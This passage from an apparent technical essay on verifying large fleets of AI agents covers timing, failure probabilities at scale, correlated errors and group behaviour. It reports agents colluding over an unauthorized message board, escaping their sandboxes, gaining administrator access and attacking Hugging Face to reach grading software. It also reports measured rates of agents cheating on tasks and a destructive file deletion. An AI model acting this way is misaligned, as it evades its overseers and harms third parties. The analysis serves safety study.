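Suppose a lock service grants access to the configuration file in 30-second leases. If the holder hasn't finished by then, the service gives the lease to the next instance. A holder takes 20 seconds to read the file and generate a change. The change then has to pass through a scanner that checks everything the fleet produces for leaked passwords. The scanner handles one item at a time, taking 0.1 seconds for each, and reads don't go through it.

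If each instance can have one item in the scanner's queue, a change may have to wait for n − 1 others. It reaches the file at the latest

20 + 0.1n seconds

after the lease began. With 100 instances this is 30 seconds, which is just in time. With 150 it is 35 seconds. By then, a second instance may have held the lease for five seconds and read the file without the first change. When the second instance saves its own version, the first change disappears.

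The rules are the same for 100 instances as for 150. A model without time, in which a lease ends only when the holder has finished, would pass the check at every fleet size. The delay depends on the number of instances and the speed of the scanner, so adding a clock to the template isn't enough. If the scanner needs 0.2 seconds per item, the largest safe fleet shrinks from 100 instances to 50.

Tests with more than 100 instances may still miss the problem. The scanner can handle ten items a second. Suppose each instance waits a minute on average after one item has passed the scanner before it submits the next. With 300 instances, the scanner is idle about half the time, and most items get through in well under a second. The scanner reaches its capacity at about 600 instances. Above that, the average delay with n instances is roughly n/10 − 60 seconds. With 700 instances the delay is 10 seconds,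 so an average change reaches the file just as the lease expires.

Rate limits can have the same effect. If the company's model provider allows 1,000 requests a minute, ten instances can make 100 each, but 400 can make only 2.5 each. A lease may then expire while the instance holding it waits to make another request.

A long delay contributed to a large outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in October 2025. According to AWS, two programs were applying plans for the internet addresses of a database service. One checked that its plan was newer than the existing one, but then took unusually long to apply it. Meanwhile, the other program applied a newer plan. Because the first program's check was now out of date, the program overwrote the newer plan with its older one.

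The write token from the previous section prevents this kind of error because the server rejects writes with an old number, whatever caused the delay. The configuration file therefore stays safe under any load, but the fleet may stop making progress. If every change takes more than ten seconds to pass the scanner, the server rejects them all for arriving too late, and the instances add to the queue by retrying.

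Limiting the queue helps keep the fleet working. If the scanner holds at most 90 items and refuses any more, every accepted change gets through in nine seconds and reaches the file within 29 seconds, whatever the fleet size, though some instances have to try again later. After its outage, AWS planned to limit incoming work to another of its systems based on queue length (InfoQ, 2025).

### A channel that nobody designed

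In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It meant to keep the agents apart, but they communicated through a message board that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls unauthorized. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents on the board, each in its own *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The counts come from an investigation by two independent organizations, METR and Redwood Research.

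A model of the intended tests would have had no step for sending a message. If no instance can affect another, checking one instance is enough to establish a property of each instance at every fleet size. That argument fails here because agents could affect each other through the message board. According to OpenAI, they could share discoveries and continue each other's work, which may have let them do far more than any could have done alone. The communication often began when one agent left a note and others noticed it. A larger fleet has more instances that might leave or find such a note.

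The proof for the write token allows any messages between instances, so it would still hold if 1,200 of them shared a message board. But it assumes that instances can change the file only through the server. In the July incident, agents also gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. An instance with that kind of access to the configuration server could change the file or the record of who holds the token, and a proof about the server's rules wouldn't cover this.

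### What holds for any population in a model of the incident

*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) models the decision to join the attack as a *mean-field game*, in which many interchangeable agents respond to what the population does as a whole rather than to particular other agents.

The agents on the board could easily get correct answers to their tasks by cheating. They believed the grading software would check how they got the answers, although the version OpenAI was running didn't. Most of the agents that joined at the peak wanted information about the grading software or access to it. In Graber's model, an attack gives an agent a chance to make a cheated answer look legitimate.

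Let π be the probability that an agent assigns to such a check. In the model, attacking can be worthwhile only if, at some point,

π × (ψ + εaM) > (1 − π) × η.

M is the number of agents on the board. ψ is the rate at which a single attacker can fix its own record, and a is how much each attacker speeds up the search for a method that works for everyone. ε is the weight an agent gives to that shared benefit, and η is the agent's perceived risk of getting caught.

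Graber proves that if π = 0, no agent attacks, regardless of the other quantities and how many agents arrive. An agent that is sure nobody will check its answer has nothing to gain by attacking. But applying this as a policy would mean convincing the agents that nobody checks for cheating, which would defeat the purpose of the test.

Graber prefers another result that also holds for any population. If neither a single agent nor the whole group can alter the records, and the agents see some risk in attacking, no agent attacks unless it is completely certain of a check. Graber admits that this is close to true by definition, because the model gives agents no reason to attack except to alter the records.

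When agents can alter the records, the guarantee depends on the size of the population. No agent attacks if π is at most

η / (ψ + η + εa × the peak value of M).

If η and ψ are both 1 and εa is 0.01, for example, the limit is 1/3 for a peak of 100 agents, 1/5 for 300 and 1/8 for 600. If the agents believe there is a 20 percent chance of a check, the theorem rules out an attack by a population that peaks at 300 or fewer, but not by a larger one.

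Graber acknowledges that this model doesn't reproduce the episode. One reason is that the agents weren't interchangeable. About a dozen made the important discoveries and directed others, around a hundred reproduced and packaged the results, and roughly 700 used them. The agents also didn't all run the same AI model, and Greenblatt attributes about 5 percent of the activity to a second one. Graber's later versions take the discovery times from the record. The best of them also give agents different beliefs, and match five of the six features that Graber compared. One of these versions has no interaction between agents. The theorems are correct for any population of the agents they describe, but the real population included coordinators that the model leaves out.

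### Monitoring a fleet while it runs

An operator can check some assumptions only during a run. A simple monitor might compare the scanner's longest delay with the ten seconds the lease allows. More elaborate monitors are designed to predict violations.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether a stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. The system uses recorded runs to estimate how often each combination of facts leads to each of the others. Of 184 recorded steps that started with the robot in the kitchen and the stove off, 31 ended with the stove on, so the estimated probability is about 17 percent. During a run, the system calculates the chance that the agent will stay safe and intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold.

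In simulated driving, the monitor with a 30 percent threshold gave warnings between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation and raised no false alarms in the safe test runs. With a 50 percent threshold, its false-alarm rate was 75 percent. In simulated household tasks, the agent behaved unsafely 40.63 percent of the time without the monitor. A 90 percent threshold with an immediate stop reduced this to 2.60 percent, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 59.38 to 10.42 percent.

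The system learns its probabilities before deployment and doesn't update them. If the recordings come from a fleet of ten, the probabilities may be wrong for 400, where instances wait longer for the lease. The statistical guarantee that Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give covers error from a limited number of recordings, but not error from leaving out a relevant fact. If the facts don't include the scanner's delay, the system can't distinguish a holder with plenty of time from one whose change will arrive late. The experiments used 30 recordings per scenario, but the guarantee requires at least 185 for driving and 530 for household tasks.

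*AgentGuard* (2025) presents a monitor that keeps learning during a run. It observes an agent's inputs and outputs, converts them into events, and updates a model of how likely each event is to follow from the agent's current situation and action. A model checker then calculates probabilities from this model. Such a monitor can adapt to a new version or a heavier load once it has seen enough new events. But a model of one agent can't by itself reveal a failure that depends on what several agents do.

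In the late write, for example, the holder requests a lease, reads the file and submits a change, and each action looks normal on its own. To detect the failure, a monitor has to compare the lock service's record of who held the lease with the time the change reached the file. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) argues more generally that monitors inspecting one call or message at a time can't express properties of a whole run. Dantas and colleagues consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on language-model agents, but find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short periods.

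Monitoring also has to be switched on. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not in the tests that led to the July incident. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI improved that system using what it learned from the incident, so it might not work as well on a different kind of breach.

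### Whether isolation restores the assumption

An operator could enforce isolation so that instances again communicate only through the modelled channels, as the model assumes. The queue limit does the same for the assumption about delay. Isolation is a sensible approach, but OpenAI had also intended to isolate its agents and had tested the sandbox, and the agents still got past it by using previously unknown flaws. Heavy agent activity had already caused an outage of the shared service on 4 July. OpenAI's rebuild of the service incidentally deleted an earlier message board, but the agents had set up a new one by 8 July.

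OpenAI has since described stricter isolation, network controls designed to keep working even if one part fails, and continuous testing with simulated attacks. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers believe better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

An operator who relies on isolation in a proof would need evidence that it works in the running fleet. The operator first has to list everything the instances share, including caches, logs and storage, and then show for each item that nothing one instance does can change what another receives. One test is to send the same requests from an instance twice, once while the others are active and once while they are off, and compare the responses. A difference in content or timing can reveal a channel between instances, but finding no difference doesn't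 prove that there is no channel.

The tests also need to resemble the real deployment. OpenAI found that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning were the main cause of the incident, so short tests with a few instances could easily have missed it. A company should test with as many instances as it plans to run, for as long as they will run, and repeat the tests for each new model. It can also plant a harmless unauthorized channel and measure how long its monitors take to detect it.

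The instances in the configuration fleet can't be completely isolated from one another, because they all share a file. One instance can leave the others a message in a comment. Even if the server deleted all comments, an instance could send a signal by choosing when to request the write token. A proof that assumes the instances don't communicate therefore can't apply to them. The proof for the write token assumes only that the server is the sole route to the file. The company still needs evidence for that assumption, but it can concentrate on who has access to one server instead of trying to rule out communication between all 79,800 pairs of instances in a fleet of 400.

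## Failure probabilities when the number of instances grows

Nobody can prove that a language model will never write a harmful setting, the way one can prove that a server never accepts writes from two instances at once. The company can only estimate how often it happens. A cutoff doesn't help with that estimate, because it determines only whether something can happen, not how likely it is. An ordinary model checker makes no distinction between a step that an instance takes half the time and one that it takes once in a trillion tries. If one instance can save a harmful setting, however rarely, then "no instance ever saves a harmful setting" fails for a fleet of any size.

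### How the chance of any failure grows

If each of n instances fails on a given day with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails follows the formula from the first section:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each instance has a probability p of 0.0001 of failing on a given day, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure that day is about 1 percent for 100 instances, 10 percent for 1,000 and 63 percent for 10,000. Running instances for longer has the same effect as running more of them, so 100 instances running for 100 days also have about a 63 percent chance of at least one failure.

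If each of n instances has the same fixed failure probability p above zero, the chance of at least one failure approaches 1 as n grows, so no limit below 1 holds for every n. To keep that chance under a limit, p has to fall as n rises. The chance is never more than the sum of the individual probabilities, so p ≤ 0.01/n is enough to keep it at or below 1 percent. Under this rule, p must be one tenth as large for a fleet ten times the size.

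Reviewers could in principle provide that reliability. Suppose each instance has a 0.0001 chance of writing a harmful change, and each reviewer independently misses such a change one time in ten. Each added reviewer then makes a harmful change ten times less likely to go live. To keep the chance of any harmful change going live within 1 percent, a fleet of 10,000 needs two reviewers per change, and a fleet of a million needs four. But this calculation assumes that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, and copies of one model often make related mistakes.

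Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes safety tests of AI models, including one that measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8 percent of runs. At that rate, the chance of at least one case of cheating in 100 independent runs is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55 percent.

The rates are uncertain. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. That interval puts the chance of at least one case of cheating in 100 runs between 70 and 99.97 percent.

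### Why a test rate is not a deployment rate

The 55 percent applies to 100 runs of Gray Swan's test, not to 100 of the company's tickets. The 0.8 percent rate is an average over 25 scenarios. The model could cheat in 0.8 percent of runs in every scenario, or in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a company whose work resembles that one scenario would almost certainly see cheating within 100 runs, while a company whose work resembles the others would see none. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files, and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. How often the configuration agent gets a similar opportunity depends on its tickets.

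Instructions also affect the failure rate. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. For ten independent runs, that lowers the chance that at least one involves cheating from 98 to 59 percent. But for four of the models, an instruction not to cheat led to more cheating.

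Measured cheating rates also depend on how carefully the runs are checked. Earlier audits found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs from the hacking benchmark Cybench and in 3.4 percent of successful runs, while Kouremetis found it in 37.1 percent of successful runs under the basic prompt. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to search recorded runs for cheating, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

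### How many clean tests a guarantee needs

Suppose a company builds N tests that closely resemble its real work, and the agent passes all of them. If the agent fails each test independently with probability p, it passes all N with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. This is below 5 percent when p is more than about 3/N, since e⁻³ is about 0.05. So after N passes and no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on p is about 3/N.

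After 10,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.03 percent. A failure rate that high would give a fleet of 10,000 a 95 percent chance of at least one failure, so testing as many copies as the company plans to run, once each, rules out very little. To keep the chance of any failure in that fleet below 1 percent, p has to be at most about one in a million, and showing that takes about three million clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, and the company needs about 4.7 million trials in total with no second failure.

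A 1 percent limit requires about 300 failure-free trials for every instance in the fleet. Each trial has to last as long as the period the guarantee covers. For a fleet of 10,000 instances, a one-day guarantee would take three million day-long trials, and the count starts again from zero after retraining. The trials also have to vary as much as the real work does. Three million trials spread over only 25 scenarios would give very precise failure rates for those scenarios but little information about any others.

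The company could instead run all 10,000 instances together and count each day of the whole fleet as one trial. After 300 days without a failure, the upper bound on the chance of any failure in a day is 3/300, or 1 percent. This takes the same three million instance-days, but it requires only the days to be independent, not the instances. The bound applies to a fleet of 10,000 and doesn't extend to one of 20,000.

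### When instances share a fault

Copies of one model have the same weights, so an input that misleads one may mislead many. Suppose that on one day in a thousand, a misleading page appears in the documentation that all instances read. On such a day each instance fails with probability 0.1, and on other days none fails. The chance that a given instance fails on a given day is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, as before, but the fleet's failures are now concentrated on the days when the page appears.

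| Event on a given day | Independent failures | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| One given instance fails | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| At least one of 100 instances fails | 1% | 0.1% |
| At least one of 10,000 instances fails | 63% | 0.1% |
| Two given instances both fail | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least 900 of 10,000 instances fail | Practically zero | 0.1% |

A fleet of 10,000 instances averages one failure a day whether the failures are independent or come from the shared fault. If they are independent, most days have zero, one or two failures. The shared fault may cause no failures for years and then make about a thousand instances fail together.

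In the shared case, the chance of any failure stays below 0.1 percent at every fleet size, but only because instances never fail on ordinary days. If each instance also had an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing on an ordinary day, the chance of any failure would be about 1 percent for 10,000 instances and 63 percent for a million. Shared faults make a failure somewhere in the fleet less likely than it would be if all failures were independent, but if instances have any such chance of failing on ordinary days, the chance of at least one failure still approaches 1 as the fleet grows.

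They also weaken tests. If the company ran three million trials on a single ordinary day, none would fail, and it would learn nothing about the misleading page.

For two reviewers, a standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. If they miss a harmful change with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both miss it with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

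Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of two reviewers with error rates of 10 and 5 percent. If the errors are independent, both reviewers fail 0.5 percent of the time. If the weaker reviewer makes every error the better one makes, both fail 5 percent of the time, so the weaker reviewer adds nothing.

To measure the correlation, Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims, and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the example above, these values would raise the chance that both reviewers fail from 0.5 percent to 2.9 percent for models from the same family and 2.2 percent for models from different families. The measured benefit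 of choosing a reviewer from another developer was small, since pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8 percent of false claims and mixed pairs 8.9 percent. The two models' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models gave only about as much information as two independent votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. If 15 models were each wrong 20 percent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on only about 0.4 percent of questions.

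Some correlations are hard to predict from what developers publish. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so the correlation may not disappear as models improve.

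These studies compare different models. Copies of one model probably share even more errors when they see the same input, though different tickets and notes may make their errors less alike. Instances can also pick up failures from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that in networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

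### What has a limit at every fleet size

If a given instance fails with probability at most 0.0001 *whatever the other instances do*, that limit holds in a fleet of any size. It limits the risk to the customer whose ticket the instance handles, but the company is responsible for every instance, and the probability that at least one fails can exceed 0.0001.

The per-instance bound also limits the probability of large failures. The expected share of the fleet that fails is at most 0.0001, even when failures are correlated, because expectations add regardless of correlation. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a share of at least x fails is at most 0.0001/x. The probability that 1 percent or more of the instances fail is therefore at most 1 percent, for every n and any correlation. For a share of 9 percent, the limit is 0.11 percent, and the probability in the misleading page example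 is close to that limit.

A design that tolerates some faulty instances can use this limit. If Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano's method for fault-tolerance ratios gives a ratio of 20 percent, the property fails with probability at most 0.0001/0.2, or 0.05 percent, at any fleet size. The assumption about "whatever the other instances do" is the weak point, because tests of single agents can't support it if agents start to cheat when they see others cheat.

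When a template includes probabilities, software can check limits of this kind. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2019) use the same forms of action as the train-gate controller, but each action can have several outcomes with known probabilities. A *scheduler* chooses which agent acts next and which action it takes, and the outcome is random. The scheduler can follow any strategy, so it can represent an arbitrary chooser.

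Properties are written in a logic called PLTL, for example:

Pmax ≤ 0.3 [ F<5 (win, 1) ].

F<5 means "in fewer than five steps", and (win, 1) means that agent 1 is in a winning state. The formula means that, under every scheduler, agent 1 has at most a 30 percent chance of winning in that time.

The method uses the same kind of counter abstraction as for robot swarms, and tracks only the m agents that the property mentions individually. When one of the other agents leaves a state, the abstract scheduler chooses whether that agent was the last one there. Lomuscio and Pirovano prove that if an upper limit on a probability holds in the abstract model, it holds in every system with more than m agents. For any scheduler in a real system, they construct an abstract one that makes the corresponding choices equally often. Each abstract run then has the combined probability of all the real runs it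 represents, so the abstract maximum can't be lower than the real one. A system with exactly m agents needs a separate check.

Suppose each instance does one job, which fails with probability 0.0001, and the environment records any failure. The abstract model gives a probability of 0.0001 that instance 1 eventually fails. It gives a probability of 1 that some instance eventually fails, because it never runs out of instances that have yet to do their job. In a real fleet of any size, that probability is below 1, so the limit "below 1" holds for every real fleet but fails in the abstract model. When a limit fails in the abstract model, the method gives no answer. Some of these gaps are unavoidable because the general problem is undecidable.

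Lomuscio and Pirovano tested the method on robots that search for food and carry it to a nest. A resting robot starts to search with probability 0.5, and a searching robot finds food with probability 0.3 at each step. They found upper limits on the chance that a swarm of any size brings back two units of food in a given time:

| Time limit in steps | Chance of two units is at most |
|---|---|
| 6 | 50% |
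| 8 | 75% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 12 | 95% |
| 14 | 99% |

Building the abstract model took 48 seconds and produced 277,593 states. With longer searches or distances, it often exceeded the limit of 150 seconds.

These numbers are upper limits on how well the swarm can do and don't guarantee that it finds any food. They also apply to six steps rather than a fixed length of time. In this model only one action happens at a time, so extra robots don't give the swarm extra actions within six steps. In a real fleet, extra instances add more actions per minute. If 400 instances each act once a minute, six steps take less than a second, so we can infer almost nothing about a working day from a six-step limit.

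*A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, a longer version of the work by Lomuscio and Pirovano, allows several kinds of agent and covers the whole logic, including lower limits such as "an object reaches its destination with probability above 0.7". Its examples include robots on a track and the jamming of a radio channel. Lomuscio and Pirovano handle faults during a run in separate work. A simple way to include such faults is to give every step a small chance of taking the agent to a faulty state, from which it may do anything.

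### When more instances make success likelier

The formula for the probability that at least one instance fails also gives the probability that at least one instance finds the bug, so adding instances can help too. Lomuscio and Pirovano's *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* uses this to find emergence thresholds for collective systems, where it doesn't matter how many agents take the same action.

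In a large enough swarm, some robot will almost certainly take each action that is possible at a given step. The method first assumes that this always happens and calculates the probability y that the property holds within a fixed number of steps. If y is larger than the required probability x, the property has an emergence threshold. The swarm only has to be large enough for every possible sequence of actions to occur with probability at least x/y. For example, if robots go left or right with equal probability in a single step, n robots cover both directions with probability 1 − 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, so five robots are enough for 90 percent.

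The test case was a group of simulated ants that have to visit every cell of a grid, each moving to the neighbouring cell with the fewest recorded visits. On a 3 × 3 grid, with the shortest time limit that could be met at all, 16 ants were enough for a 25 percent chance of success and 51 for 99 percent. On a 5 × 5 grid, the numbers were 70 and 183. Fewer ants might also be enough, because the method counts every possible sequence of actions, whether or not the task needs it. The calculation for a 10 × 10 grid timed out.

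### Cutoffs for events with probability 1

*Reachability in Networks of Register Protocols under Stochastic Schedulers* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2016) proves a cutoff result for whether something eventually happens with probability 1, as heads does if someone keeps tossing a coin. Lomuscio and Pirovano later wrote, in the longer version of their work, that they knew of no cutoff results for systems with probabilities.

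In this model, identical processes share one register, like a status field, that holds one of finitely many values. Reading and writing are separate steps. A scheduler picks each step at random from those available, and the question is whether some process eventually reaches a target state.

Whether a fleet of fixed size succeeds with probability 1 depends on what it can reach, not on the exact probabilities. The fleet has finitely many joint states, so if it can still reach the target from every joint state it can get into, it keeps getting new chances and succeeds with probability 1. If it can get into a dead end, it does so with positive probability, and its chance of success is below 1. Cutoffs can settle this kind of reachability question.

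Bouyer and colleagues prove that every such system has a stable cutoff. At every size above the cutoff, the system reaches the target with probability 1 if the cutoff is *positive*, and with probability below 1 if it is *negative*. The proof relies on the fact that after one process reads or writes a value, any other process in the same state can immediately do the same, so a larger fleet can imitate a smaller one.

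One of their examples has n stages. To get past stage i, a process has to read the number i in the register, and the process that wrote it has to go back to the start. Reaching the last stage takes n processes. Since every process can always return to the start, they can recover from any wrong move, and n is a positive cutoff. In another example, processes can leave the start only while the register contains 0. If the first process to leave immediately writes 1, the others can't leave, and the first can't reach the target without them. This can happen with any number of processes, so the cutoff is negative.

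Cutoffs are at most doubly exponential in the size of the template, and some negative cutoffs are exponential. A fleet one instance short of such a cutoff still succeeds with probability 1, but adding one more lowers that probability below 1. Tests of small fleets would not reveal this drop. An algorithm can determine whether the cutoff is positive or negative, but it may need exponential memory.

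The theorem also fails if a process can read and write in a single atomic step. Bouyer and colleagues give an example in which the target is reached with probability 1 exactly when the number of processes is odd. The write token and the shared budget both rely on such steps for safety, so this theorem doesn't cover them.

An event that has probability 1 can also take arbitrarily long to happen. Suppose the configuration fleet can get past a blocked change only through a step that the model takes once in a trillion tries, and the fleet makes a million tries a day. The fleet will get past it with probability 1, but this will take about 2,700 years on average.

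## How measured behaviour of language-model groups changes with their size

A limit on how often one instance fails carries over to a fleet only if the limit holds regardless of what the other instances do. Language-model agents that read each other's work influence each other, so researchers have begun to measure whole groups. Researchers can test only some group sizes, and a company running 400 instances needs to know whether a result from ten or fifty agents still applies.

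### A naming game with two to 10,000 agents

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents play a *naming game*. At each step, the software picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then sees what the other chose, and remembers its last five meetings. The prompt doesn't include the group's size. A group counts as having agreed once 98 percent of its recent meetings produce a match.

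The words came in pairs likely to reveal a bias, such as "White" and "African". Agreeing on either word earned the same points, so if groups kept choosing the same one, the preference must have come from the model or the interaction.

Running thousands of agents on a language model would cost too much. But an agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five meetings can have only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories. Flint and colleagues gave the model a prompt for each memory, recorded the probability of each word, and let simulated agents draw their words from this table. The results closely matched those of agents that called the model every time. The researchers used this method for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B, with eleven pairs of words.

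Individual GPT-4o agents had almost no preference between "White" and "African", but groups did, and the preference grew with size:

| Agents | Runs that ended in agreement on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Someone who tested only groups of three would have concluded that either word could easily win. Interaction can also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more lean towards "gay".

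For most combinations of model and words, every run ended with the same word once the group exceeded a certain size. That size was 2 for Llama with "short" and "tall", and around 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". But Llama groups agreed less often as they grew when the words were "old" and "young" or "less" and "more".

Group size may not be the only cause of these differences. *Same Contacts, Different Rooms* (2026) points out that changing the size of a group also changes how often each pair interacts. A round of the naming game has as many meetings as there are agents, so on average each pair meets once per round in a group of three, but about once in 500 rounds in a group of 1,000.

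### The equation for a very large group

In a very large group, luck in individual meetings averages out, and only the share of agents with each memory matters. The *mean-field limit* is a set of equations for how these shares change. If x_k is the share of agents with memory k, then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after it meets an agent with memory j. The term −x_k accounts for agents that had memory k and have since met another agent. The double sum accounts for agents that end up with memory k, since x_i x_j is how often an agent with memory i meets one with memory j. Each of the 1,365 memories has one equation, and the equations become exact as the group grows without bound.

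A *fixed point* is a set of shares that stays the same because arrivals balance departures, so that x_k = Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j) for every k. In the naming game, the fixed points are nearly always full agreement on one word or the other. A fixed point is stable if the group returns to it after a small disturbance, and its *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points that lead to it.

A simpler game shows how this works. Suppose each agent remembers the last three words it heard and says the more common one. If a share x of the words in use are A, an agent says A with probability

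3x²(1 − x) + x³.

At x = 0.6 this is 0.648, so A's share grows, and at x = 0.4 it is 0.352, so A's share shrinks. The boundary between the two basins is at 50 percent. Suppose the agents have a slight preference for A, which moves the boundary to 40 percent. If each agent's first choice is a coin toss, B wins only if fewer than 40 percent of the agents start with A. The chance of this is 17 percent with ten agents, 1.8 percent with 100, and less than one in a billion with 1,000. Both agreements are stable, but a large group almost never starts in the basin of B.

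Flint and colleagues found this for some models and words. For other models and words, agreement on the less favoured word was unstable, so a few dissenters could undo it. For Llama with "less" and "more", agreement on either word was unstable, which explains why large groups stayed mixed.

### Why such a threshold is not a cutoff

The thresholds in the naming game concern what *usually* happens, so they don't establish what *can* happen, as a cutoff for a safety property does. They resemble a stable cutoff, or the emergence thresholds for robot swarms, in that the outcome appears not to change above a certain size. All 1,000 GPT-4o agents could still choose "White" at every meeting, although this is extremely unlikely. A model checker would therefore find the same two possible agreements for three agents as for 1,000. The 100 percent in the table is rounded, and even 100,000 runs without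 an agreement on "White" would only put the probability of one below about 0.003 percent.

Flint and colleagues also had to simulate groups beyond a threshold to find it. With "Black" and "White", Qwen groups well below 10,000 could still end with either word, and runs at those sizes alone wouldn't have shown where this would stop. A cutoff proof doesn't require simulating large systems. The mean-field equations apply beyond the simulated sizes and predict which word wins in a large enough group, but they don't predict how large the group must be.

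Each threshold applies only to the model, pair of words and prompt it was measured with. When the words were "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences. A company that switched to another model would therefore have to measure its threshold again, whereas the cutoff of k + 1 for locks holds for every template that meets the theorem's conditions.

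The game is also much simpler than real work. Flint and colleagues got similar results when agents added short explanations to their choices, but only for a limited range of sizes. An agent that edits configuration files has far too many possible contexts for anyone to list its choice probabilities in a table.

### Groups that stop agreeing as they grow

Earlier work suggested that language-model agents can agree only in groups below a certain size. In experiments that first appeared in 2024, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, gave each agent one of two opinions at random. One agent at a time then saw a list of everyone else's opinions and chose again. If m is the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second, most models chose the first opinion with a probability close to

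P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1].

The number β is the *majority force*. At β = 0 an agent chooses between the two options at random, and at β = 2 it joins a 60 percent majority 69 percent of the time. A lasting majority can form only if β is above 1. For all the agents to agree within a reasonable time, β has to be above roughly half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

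As groups grew, the required β rose while the measured β of most models fell. De Marzo and colleagues called the size at which the two are equal the *critical group size*. It was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test tended to have larger critical group sizes.

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) traced the limit to how agents handle a long list. When the prompt also gave GPT-4o the number of agents with each opinion, β no longer fell as the group grew, and the critical size disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 had no critical size even without these counts. GPT-4o could also identify the more common opinion in a long list when the prompt asked for nothing else. The difficulty may therefore lie in using the list while making another decision rather than in reading it.

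Itkin's definition of agreement is looser, requiring only a lasting majority. DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9 at every group size, so Itkin lists its critical size as infinite. By De Marzo and colleagues' rule, a β of 1.9 is enough for full agreement in groups of up to about 45. In a much larger group, the formula predicts that about 97 percent of agents would share an opinion at any time, but never all of them. Whether that counts as agreement depends on the task. An operator can avoid the problem by having the orchestration software count the votes and give each agent the totals.

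Agents also struggle to agree when they have to negotiate. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one of these numbers. The agents had no reason to prefer one number over another. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a reason, saw all the other proposals, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

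In 600 runs with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, groups of four reached a valid agreement 46.6 percent of the time, while groups of 16 did so 33.3 percent of the time. Most failed groups ran out of time, so the failures were mainly of liveness. With more rounds, the larger groups might have done better.

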